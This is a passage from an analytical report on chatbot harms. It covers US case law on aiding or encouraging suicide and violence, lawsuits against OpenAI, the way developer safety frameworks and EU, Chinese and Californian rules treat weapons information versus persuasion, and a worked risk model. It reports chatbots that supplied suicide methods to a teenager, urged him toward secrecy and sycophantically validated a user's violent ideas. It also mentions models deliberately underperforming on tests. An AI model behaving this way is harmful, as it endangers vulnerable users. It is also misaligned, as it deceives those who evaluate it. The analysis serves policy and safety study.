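In the United States, the First Amendment adds another limit by protecting much speech in favour of violence. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can't punish someone for advocating lawless action unless the words are directed at producing it imminently and are likely to do so. Three later cases show how courts have treated instructions, encouragement and pressure.

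In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. For the purposes of the ruling, the publisher conceded that it had intended to help criminals. The federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not block the suit, because publishing detailed instructions with that intent can amount to aiding a murder. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the publisher was liable.

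*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) concerned a former nurse in Minnesota who posed online as a suicidal young woman, urged people to kill themselves and explained methods to them. Two of them died. State law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist a suicide. Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging because they covered too much protected speech, including general discussion. It upheld the ban on assisting. The court interpreted assisting as giving someone what they need to carry out the act, which can be done with words alone. A judge later convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting one of the suicides.

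Under these two rulings, a person who did what Martin's chatbot did would be in more legal trouble than one who did what Joel's app did. *Commonwealth v. Carter* shows that encouragement can also be a crime if it is forceful enough. Michelle Carter, who was 17, had pressed her boyfriend for weeks to end his life. He began an attempt, became frightened and stopped, and she told him to continue. A Massachusetts judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, basing the conviction on that last instruction and not on her earlier messages. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, reasoning that her pressure had overcome the will of a vulnerable person who relied on her.

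### Which distinctions apply to a chatbot

The first two cases depended on what a person meant to do. The publisher had conceded its purpose, and Minnesota's law required intent. No settled legal doctrine treats a language model as having its own purpose, and a developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests does not share the aims of a user who gets around the refusal. An operator who deployed a chatbot to help poisoners would be in much the same position as the manual's publisher, but none of the four cases in the table involves such an operator.

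Other distinctions still apply because a judge can find them in a transcript without deciding whether the model intended anything. Like Melchert-Dinkel, and unlike a printed manual, a chatbot writes to a particular person and answers that person's questions. A transcript also shows how vulnerable the user seemed, whether he hesitated, and how the model responded if he did. The Raines say that when their son wanted his family to stop him, ChatGPT asked him to keep his thoughts within the chat. That exchange resembles the one that decided Carter's case, though ChatGPT's reply was less direct than an order to continue.

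Carter's conviction also required only recklessness, not proof that she wanted her boyfriend to die. Recklessness roughly means going ahead despite a grave danger that one recognises or that any reasonable person would. Employees who knew that a model was encouraging suicidal users and left it running might meet that standard. Their knowledge would be hard to prove, because 377 automated flags don't show that an employee read any of the messages.

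Some plaintiffs nevertheless use the language of criminal law in civil suits. IT-Online reports that three suits filed in October 2026, including the Habib family's, accuse OpenAI of manslaughter and of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide. The plaintiffs will have difficulty proving that any aid or encouragement was deliberate.

Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge cases that conversations with chatbots deserve the same protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The comparison helps OpenAI only partly, because the manual in *Rice* was a book and the court still let the suit proceed. But that publisher had conceded that it meant to help criminals, and OpenAI has made no such concession. A judge rejected a similar free-speech argument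 from the companion-app company Character.AI and allowed most of the claims in that suit to go ahead (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Other judges don't have to follow that ruling.

### Suing over a defective product

Most plaintiffs avoid the problem of intent by treating the chatbot as a defective product. Jacobs reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman in test of who is liable* that Florida's lawyers write that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters and that vulnerable people "have been encouraged into suicide". This wording links assistance to the shootings and encouragement to the suicides. But the state is suing for unfair trade practices, negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to Engadget's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged 'exploitation of users'* (2026),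 and none of these claims requires proof that OpenAI wanted anyone to die.

The Raines also sue mainly over ChatGPT's design and OpenAI's failure to warn users of its dangers. In California, a product's design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The parents allege, for example, that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT never to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed suicide. A jury could find that such an instruction made the product unsafe without deciding whether a particular reply helped Adam or influenced him. The same design would have produced both the technical details and the emotional replies.

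OpenAI disputes that product liability rules apply to ChatGPT. Its lawyers in the Tumbler Ridge cases describe ChatGPT as a dynamic online service, not a static, tangible product. If judges accept this argument, the plaintiffs could still claim negligence, but they would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

Treating the chatbot as a product also doesn't settle whether the user's own choice caused the harm. In Raine, OpenAI argues that to the extent the death had any cause, Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to it. Part of that defence is that his use was unforeseeable, which will be difficult to maintain if OpenAI's software really did flag hundreds of his messages for self-harm. The plaintiffs in the shooting cases have a harder task, because they have to connect the company to a crime committed by someone else.

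One Tumbler Ridge plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, avoids some of this by suing over what OpenAI failed to do. California law gives psychotherapists a duty to protect people their patients threaten, and Stacey argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted as a therapist for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but the court still has to decide whether the duty comes from the licence or from knowing about the danger. For this claim, it doesn't matter whether ChatGPT informed the attacker, encouraged her or did neither, as long as OpenAI knew enough to warn someone.

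### From single cases to a rate

One well-documented case can show that a pathway to harm exists. The quoted conversations show that a chatbot can give a suicidal teenager both methods and reasons for secrecy, even while repeatedly advising him to get help. It is harder to prove that such replies led to a death. The best evidence would be an act that makes no sense without the chatbot, such as Gavalas's drive to meet the imaginary truck.

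Such cases can't show how often the pathway leads to harm, however many there are. Suppose that 800 million people use a chatbot, and that 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year if it had no effect on anyone. That is 80,000 deaths, and some of those people will have discussed suicide with the chatbot. A few dozen lawsuits would be compatible with the chatbot raising the risk by 1%, which would mean 800 more deaths a year, or lowering it by 1%, which would mean 800 fewer.

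The lawsuits are also a selected sample. A family is most likely to sue when it can open the person's account and finds something terrible there. Other families never see the messages, so a chatbot's contribution to some deaths will go unnoticed. Conversations that helped someone stay alive rarely reach a court. The number of lawsuits could rise because chatbots have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because more lawyers are looking for clients.

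## How safety frameworks and laws treat the two risks

A court can study a chat history after someone has died, but a developer must decide whether to release a model before the public has used it. The largest companies base that decision partly on a safety framework, a published document that lists the dangers they test for and sets capability thresholds. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have thresholds for help with weapons, but have found it much harder to decide what to do about persuasion.

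### Google's two thresholds

In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. A model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it has no safeguards. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". It reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions, with additional expected harm on the same scale.

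"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Google gives no number for severe scale, doesn't list the high-stakes contexts, and doesn't specify how large a change in belief counts as substantial. The company therefore has a lot of discretion in deciding when a model has crossed either threshold, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

Google announced the manipulation level in September 2025, drawing on its research into how AI manipulates people (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). It still labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. On paper, the level can still delay a release, just as the weapons level can. Google assesses each new frontier model against its levels before first releasing it outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few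 trusted testers. If a model reaches a critical level, Google must write a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level, and the responsible internal body must accept it.

The two risks are treated more differently when the potential harm is significant but not severe. In April 2026, Google added "tracked" capability levels for such harm, with one for CBRN weapons but none for manipulation. A model that could contribute to a smaller chemical attack therefore gets its own risk assessment under the framework, while a model that could talk people into harm on that scale does not. Google says it may add tracked levels for other risks, and it has safety programmes outside the framework for lesser harms.

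Google gives two reasons for treating manipulation as less urgent: the harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. These reasons concern how strictly a developer should guard a model's weights against theft, not whether manipulation is dangerous. Google thinks they weigh against security measures that would greatly slow innovation. For CBRN weapons, it argues that a stolen model could do great damage because defences against some threats are hard to build. But it also argues that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be capable of the most sophisticated thefts. It recommends the same level of security for both risks.

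The two reasons are convincing for a propaganda campaign. If a group uses a model to turn voters against a candidate over several weeks, journalists can expose it, platforms can close its accounts and the candidate can reply. A released pathogen leaves much less time to respond. But these defences depend on somebody noticing. A friend would have had time to step in during the month Joel's app took to change his mind, but the app spent part of that month agreeing with him that nobody else understood him.

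### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once gave persuasion a more prominent place than Google does now. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, listed it beside weapons and cyberattacks, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as "medium". In April 2025 it dropped the category. Under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

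- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
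- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure can prevent it.

OpenAI cites its definition of severe harm and writes that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it doesn't assess persuasion against each criterion.

Severity is probably the company's strongest argument. Epidemiologists can describe how a pathogen would kill thousands of people. A persuasive model could cause that many deaths only through other people's decisions, for example by helping to start a war or a massacre, and some of those people could refuse at each step. Such a path is plausible but long, and nobody can reliably estimate its probability.

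Persuasion risk is also hard to measure. Changes in opinion predict actions poorly, and nobody can ethically test whether a model can persuade people to commit violence, so a persuasion score may not closely reflect the risk of severe harm. OpenAI tracks biology even though it has a milder version of the same problem, since good answers at a computer don't guarantee success in a laboratory.

The "net new" criterion is easier to argue either way. Propagandists persuaded millions of people long before 2021. But OpenAI's wording includes scale and cost, and in 2021 nobody could hold millions of patient, individual conversations for the price of some computing power.

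The removal is most open to criticism on the remaining requirement, that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The requirement makes some sense, because a company has less need to prepare in advance for a harm that people can correct after it starts. But persuasion can make people less willing to correct the harm. Voters who believe a false story about an election, for example, may oppose the inquiry that would expose it. The experiments are somewhat reassuring, because most of the effect of a single conversation had disappeared after some months, but this only helps if nobody has acted in the meantime.

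The criterion also applies to the outcome, however long it takes to bring about. Making a biological weapon may take months, but OpenAI counts it because the deaths would follow quickly once someone used it. If a model spent months persuading a crowd to attack a hospital, the deaths would follow the attack just as quickly, so slowness alone cannot disqualify persuasion.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review of the new version, objects to the framework's whole structure. The framework applies only to threats that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, so it treats a grave danger that is hard to measure the same way as a trivial one. OpenAI's answer is a second list, of "research categories", for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. In 2025, OpenAI added nuclear and radiological weapons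 to that list, along with a model's ability to underperform deliberately in tests.

OpenAI did not put persuasion on its list of research categories, and this is the hardest part of the decision to defend. If the problem was that nobody knew how to measure persuasion or trace it to severe harm, the list was meant for such cases. The list does include one form of persuasion, since its category for long-running autonomous action covers successful social engineering, in which a model tricks people into helping it.

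Both the removal of persuasion and the framework as a whole got a mixed reception. According to Fortune (2025), several commentators praised OpenAI for clearer risk categories, while others criticised the removal. Shyam Krishna, a researcher in AI policy, said that OpenAI appeared to be "shifting its approach". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, was happy overall to see an update but objected to the end of required safety tests for fine-tuned models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another review, describes the new structure as more sensible than the old one but raises concerns about some of the thresholds. This praise was for the document as a whole and doesn't imply support for dropping persuasion.

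The best argument for the removal came from OpenAI, which wrote that many problems of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its example was its work on standards and state laws for labelling the origin of AI-generated content. Labels may help against a faked video, but they would not help Joel, who knew he was talking to an app.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these measures requires OpenAI to find out how persuasive a model is before releasing it. The framework may change again. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company has been rewriting it because of a model's abilities in cyberattacks,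 not because of persuasion.

Anthropic had reached a similar position earlier and stated its reason more openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but left them out of the company's commitments because the company considered the capability insufficiently understood. That reason implies that the company should reconsider the exclusion as the science improves. Nearly all the large experiments on persuasion have appeared since that policy.

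### Testing people first or watching users afterwards

Manipulation soon returned to OpenAI's safety documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, sets out how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The California law defines catastrophic risk through weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of human control. That definition leaves out manipulation, so OpenAI probably included it because the European code lists it.

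OpenAI describes three tiers for CBRN weapons:

- At Tier 1, a model offers little beyond public information, or gives experts minor help.
- At Tier 2, it gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.
- At Tier 3, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole production of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention.

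OpenAI decides whether a model reaches Tier 2 by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. This is stricter than comparing it with today's tools, because a model can reach the tier without being more helpful than last year's chatbots.

For manipulation, the company provides a short paragraph instead of tiers. It calls its approach exploratory and says that measures such as monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing models beforehand.

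| Document | Dangerous information | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | A critical level for CBRN uplift and a lower tracked level | An exploratory critical level, with no tracked level |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, with nuclear and radiological weapons under research | Not included since April 2025 |
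| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Three CBRN tiers | Included as a risk, but without developed tiers |

OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes some sense. Its definition of harmful manipulation centres on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The damage a campaign does depends on its number of accounts, its funding and the audience it reaches, none of which can be measured by testing the model. Campaigns also leave traces that investigators can follow. Even if a test showed that a model was dangerously persuasive, it wouldn't be obvious what the developer should block. A filter can withhold a synthesis route, but much of a model's persuasive power seems to come from supplying many relevant claims quickly, which is also what makes it useful.

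Google's experiments instead test whether talking to a model changes what a person believes and does. Monitoring is a poor way to find this out because it starts only after users have been exposed, and it gives the company no figure to compare with the previous model's before deciding on a release.

The experiments may never be precise enough to trigger the threshold, a problem Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro already had. A company could find no evidence of an increase for several generations of models even if each was slightly more persuasive than the last. Larger samples would help, as would deciding in advance the smallest increase the test must be able to detect.

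The two companies are closer in practice than in their documents. Google's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring and action against accounts. After OpenAI had to withdraw its GPT-4o update, it promised to test for sycophancy before release, which fits poorly with the view that manipulation is best handled after release. OpenAI is probably right to rely mainly on monitoring for organised campaigns. Testing before release has the stronger case for what a model does to one person over many conversations, because many people would already have had those conversations by the time monitoring could confirm the problem.

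Neither test is much use if it measures only what a model can do when instructed. Google's manipulation level is part of its rules on misuse, so it covers people exploiting a model's abilities. The GPT-4o update became a problem because of how the model behaved by default. A model with ordinary persuasive ability can still harm someone by agreeing with them every night, and no capability threshold in these documents would detect that.

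### When a rival has already released the same thing

Both companies allow themselves to take competitors into account. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may judge that releasing its own model adds little risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements in a similar situation, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and only if it publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival.

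This reasoning applies better to Martin than to Joel. Martin is looking for a recipe, so if one chatbot refuses he will try the next, and a refusal protects people only if no other chatbot answers. Joel uses the app he already has and isn't looking for one that encourages violence, so another company's worse app does him no harm. If his own app had questioned his story, he might never have gone looking for one that agreed with him. A developer that relaxes its rules on manipulation because a competitor has none would therefore add to the harm.

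### Too small for the framework

Even a well-developed manipulation tier might not cover Joel's case, because OpenAI sets a high threshold for harm. The Frontier Governance Framework concerns severe harm, which includes contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage "arising from a single incident". That threshold is far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework, but still far above the harm one man with a kitchen knife is likely to cause.

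The "single incident" requirement matters as much as the number of deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot leads 200 users to kill themselves over a year, each in a different home and on different days. The total is four times the 50 deaths in the definition, yet no single incident killed more than one person. A chemical attack that killed 60 people in a station would count. OpenAI could still treat the 200 deaths as a systemic risk, since its definition is not limited to the cases it lists, but the wording does not require it to. Dangerous information mostly leads to the kind of harm this definition was designed to catch, while harmful persuasion can do a great deal of damage without causing any incident that qualifies.

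A case in which ChatGPT encourages a single user to harm himself therefore comes under product policy. The main document is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave. Its "red-line principles" covered both risks. The models should never facilitate violence or the creation of weapons of mass destruction, and OpenAI would not allow their use for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI also conceded in the document that the models in its products did not yet fully follow it.

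OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the guidance around five values, including minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one.

The next day, OpenAI announced changes meant to prevent violence by individuals, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when nothing suggests that they mean harm. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with a user of any age who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations. It plans to tell parents if it pauses a teenager's account.

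One of the changes addresses both routes. According to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, ChatGPT will restrict reconstructions of past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons, and detailed comparisons of the harm done that could add to an attacker's notoriety. The reconstructions could help someone carry out an attack, and the comparisons could motivate one, much as a remark about national publicity might have motivated the accused man in Florida.

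These rules cover cases that the frameworks don't, and OpenAI can introduce them within weeks. They are also easier to change and harder for outsiders to check. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published frontier framework, but that power doesn't cover every rule about how a chatbot should talk to a lonely user. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, which should help if it includes failures like those the non-profit Common Sense Media found. According to CNA, the group found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

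### Two European rules on manipulation

European law deals with manipulation at both scales, through separate instruments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers large-scale manipulation. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code names the same four risks as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

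The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It emphasises influence that builds up over several exchanges and that people cannot reasonably detect. OpenAI's definition also covers the strategic distortion of behaviour and election interference, but it does not mention beliefs or long conversations. The code also calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers for the four named risks. An undeveloped tier is hard to reconcile with that, although a regulator may accept for a while that the science isn't ready.

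Joel is neither a large population nor a high-stakes decision-maker, so the code's definition leaves him out as well. Article 5 of the AI Act might not. It has applied since February 2025, and it bans certain uses of AI outright instead of asking companies to assess them. For manipulation, the ban requires all of the following:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
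- Their objective *or effect* is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
- The person takes a decision that he would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The significant-harm condition stops the ban from covering every pushy advertisement. The condition sets no minimum number of victims, so a knife attack on one woman would easily meet it, and Dana's lost savings might too.

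The other conditions are harder to satisfy in Joel's case. A regulator wouldn't have to show that the company wanted him to attack anyone, because an effect is enough. But the techniques have to be "purposefully" manipulative, and the company would argue that an app that learned to agree with its users has no such purpose. The regulator would also have to show that Joel would not have gone to the house without the app, the same causal question that makes the lawsuits so difficult.

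Article 5 separately bans systems from exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This ban applies even if the system uses no manipulative technique. Joel's recent job loss might count as an economic situation, but loneliness isn't on the list. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

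Article 5 does not similarly ban telling someone how to make a poison. EU law on AI treats dangerous information mainly as a systemic risk, through the duties that the code covers, and leaves individual poisonings to criminal law. So for harm to a single person, the AI Act is more explicit about persuasion than about information, which is the opposite of the emphasis in the developers' frameworks.

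### Rules for companion chatbots in China and California

China and California have gone further in regulating the design of the products that people like Joel use. China's rules on human-like AI services date from 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft for comment in December 2025. The draft applied to services that imitate human personality and communicate with users emotionally. It barred them from encouraging or glorifying suicide and self-harm, manipulating users' emotions in ways that damage their mental health, and using "emotional traps" to lead them into unreasonable decisions. It also barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives or make them dependent.

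Under the draft, providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and step in when they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly said he was going to kill himself, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. After two hours of continuous use, the service would have to remind the user to take a break.

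California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires less. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not bots used only for customer service. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service.

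An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

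California's law would have changed little for Joel. He is an adult, he knows the app is an AI, and he never mentions suicide, so the operator could comply fully while the app agreed with him every evening. The Chinese draft would have required the provider to notice his growing dependence and intervene, perhaps in the second or third week. The provider would then have to keep judging the emotional state of every user, including those just having a bad month, and its judgements might be wrong about as often as those of the classifiers that already struggle with agreement. Some users in a country where the government has wide access to company data might reasonably prefer an app that doesn't monitor their emotions.

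## Estimating both risks together: a worked example

Frameworks and laws mostly treat the two risks separately, so it is hard to tell from them which deserves more effort. Developers' thresholds measure what a model can do, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability is only the source of a risk. The size of the risk also depends on who uses the model and what they do afterwards. Counting the additional harmful acts that result from dangerous information and from persuasion puts both risks in the same unit.

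### Building the formula

This example covers one kind of act, such as releasing a homemade poisonous gas indoors, over one year. N people use a chatbot, and a share p of them would intend the act even if the chatbot did not exist, as Martin did. Someone who intends it succeeds with probability c without the model's help, so the expected number of acts without the model is Npc.

The model can change two things. It can multiply the chance of success by an uplift factor u, where 1 means no help. It can also expose a share e of users to persuasion towards the act, and each exposed person then has an added chance d of forming the intent. The share of users with intent rises from p to p + ed, so the model adds this many acts:

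N[(p + ed)cu − pc]

Multiplying out the brackets splits the total into three parts:

- Information, Npc(u − 1): extra successes among people who would have tried anyway.
- Persuasion, Nedc: acts by people the model persuaded, who would have succeeded without its help.
- Interaction, Nedc(u − 1): extra successes among people the model both persuaded and helped.

Suppose that N is 100 million, p is 1 in a million, c is 0.01, u is 1.4, e is 1 in 10,000 and d is 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, except for the 1.4, which is borrowed from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. With these numbers, 100 users have the intent from the start, and one of them would succeed without help. The model's help adds 0.4 acts. The model also exposes 10,000 people to persuasion, and ten of them form the intent. Those ten would commit 0.1 acts without help, and the help adds another 0.04.

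Now suppose the developer installs a filter that removes 95% of the uplift, so that u falls from 1.4 to 1.02.

| Acts added per year | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Persuasion | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Interaction | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.54 | 0.122 |

The filter prevents more than three-quarters of the added acts, and persuasion accounts for by far the largest share of the rest. Making the filter perfect would prevent another 0.022 acts a year, while halving d would prevent 0.051. A real filter that blocks 95% of dangerous answers may remove less than 95% of the uplift, because determined users will rephrase their questions until one gets through.

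### Why persuasion matters more for easy acts

Dividing the persuasion part by the information part gives:

persuasion ÷ information = ed ÷ [p(u − 1)]

N and c cancel out, leaving a ratio of 0.25 without the filter and 5 with it. The two parts are equal when u is 1.1, so with these numbers the persuasion part is larger whenever the model raises the chance of success by less than a tenth.

Although c drops out of the ratio, it limits how large u can be, because nobody's chance of success can exceed 100%. A novice with a 1% chance of making a poisonous gas could in principle become many times more likely to succeed. An adult with a kitchen knife might already have a 90% chance of hurting someone, so u could be at most 1.11. If u were 1.01 and the other inputs stayed the same, persuasion would add ten times as many acts as information.

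The other inputs would probably change too. More people already intend to stab someone than to gas a building, so p would be higher and the information would help more people. But d may also be higher, since persuading an angry man to stab someone is presumably easier than persuading him to make poison gas. If p and d both rose tenfold, the ratio would not change.

### Which inputs anyone has measured

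Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI use a similar calculation for cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage, then compare the result with that for a world without AI. They think their method would also work for harmful manipulation, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the risk of biological attacks by "lone wolves" (individuals or very small groups) into six parameters. One of them, close to p, is the share of people who would try to make a virus in a given year. He judges this to be between 0.01 and 0.3 per million, depending on their training.

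| Input | Nearest evidence | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| N, users | Companies' own counts | Some people have several accounts or use several chatbots |
| p, prior intent | Righetti's 0.01 to 0.3 per million | It is a judgement, and about a different act |
| c, success without the model | 6.6% of the internet-only group finished the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues | The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to carry out an attack |
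| u, uplift | 1.42 for a typical task in the same trial (0.74 to 2.62) | It covers one kind of laboratory work and models from mid-2025 |
| e, exposure | Signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of the Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?* | It counts conversations instead of people, and the actions were not specifically violent |
| d, added intent | Petitions, donations and small investments | No experiment has measured intent to do serious harm |

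So only N is well known. Researchers have measured u for something similar and have a loose proxy for e. The values of p, c and d are guesses, and d will probably remain one because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, inducing real harm in an experiment would be unethical.

Expert judgement can fill some of these gaps if the experts have something to check a number against. Murray and colleagues tested this by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity specialist for review, and he objected to all three. Probably no reviewer could do the same for d, because there are no historical rates or incident reports to check 1 in 1,000 against.

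### How far the uncertainty moves the answer

The table below gives the total number of acts added per year for three values of u (the two ends of the trial's interval and the value in the example) as d varies a hundredfold. The other inputs stay fixed and there is no filter.

| | u = 0.74 | u = 1.4 | u = 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 in 10,000 | −0.25 | 0.41 | 1.65 |
| d = 1 in 1,000 | −0.19 | 0.54 | 1.88 |
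| d = 1 in 100 | 0.48 | 1.80 | 4.24 |

The trial's interval is so wide that the model could either reduce or increase the total number of acts. At 0.74, the model hinders would-be attackers, for example by giving them wrong instructions, and may prevent more acts than it causes. At the opposite corner of the table, it adds more than four acts a year to a baseline of one.

The ranking of the two routes also changes. Persuasion becomes the larger part when d exceeds 1 in 250 if u is 1.4, or about 1 in 62 if u is 2.62. We can't tell from the evidence whether the true value of d is above or below either threshold. The range for d is also invented, so the table may not contain the right answer.

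Murray and colleagues deal with this more thoroughly by asking experts for a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, then running the calculation on many random draws from those ranges. This shows which input's uncertainty contributes most to the upper end of the estimate, and so where more research would be most useful. The method cannot make a guessed range more reliable.

### One epidemic or many separate deaths

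Counting acts gives a stabbing and an epidemic the same weight. An assessor can correct this by multiplying each part of the estimate by the average harm per act, but may still not know which risk to address first.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dangerous information adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and harmful persuasion adds 100 separate killings a year. Each risk comes to 100 expected deaths a year. Over ten years, there is a 99% chance that no such attack happens, while the separate killings kill about 1,000 people.

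Someone could reasonably give priority to preventing the mass attack. It would overwhelm hospitals that could have treated the same number of injured people spread over many years, and nobody could learn from a first mistake before the damage was done. The argument for giving priority to preventing the separate killings is that they are almost certain to happen, and a developer could check each year whether a safeguard had reduced them, whereas nobody could observe a fall in the chance of a mass attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Cost matters too, because a cheap measure against the smaller risk may save more lives than an expensive one against the larger.

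Published estimates of deaths from biological attacks depend heavily on the extreme cases. Righetti considers a future in which AI lets an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that the annual chance of a lone-wolf epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% interval for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was a rise from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year.

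In a separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several hypothetical abilities. All of these are judgements about models that may not exist yet. The chatbots in the laboratory trial did not raise the completion rate by anything close to 10 percentage points.

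A rough comparison with individual harm is still possible. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 800 million users, a 1% rise in suicides meant 800 more deaths a year. A 15% rise would match the 12,000 deaths that AI adds in Righetti's scenario. If safeguards prevented 95% of those 12,000 deaths, the remaining 600 would be fewer than the 800 from a 1% rise in suicides. But if expected deaths were near the top of his interval, the remaining 5% would still be about 15,000 a year.

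Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risks of this kind, where rare, extreme outcomes cause much of the damage. They recommend modelling those outcomes separately.

### When the inputs are not independent

The formula uses one average for each input, which works only if the inputs are not correlated. This is most doubtful for vulnerable users. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations with Claude. Conversations with more vulnerable users were more likely to have the potential to distort the users' beliefs or actions, and to show signs of having done so. The people most exposed to persuasion may therefore also be the easiest to persuade.

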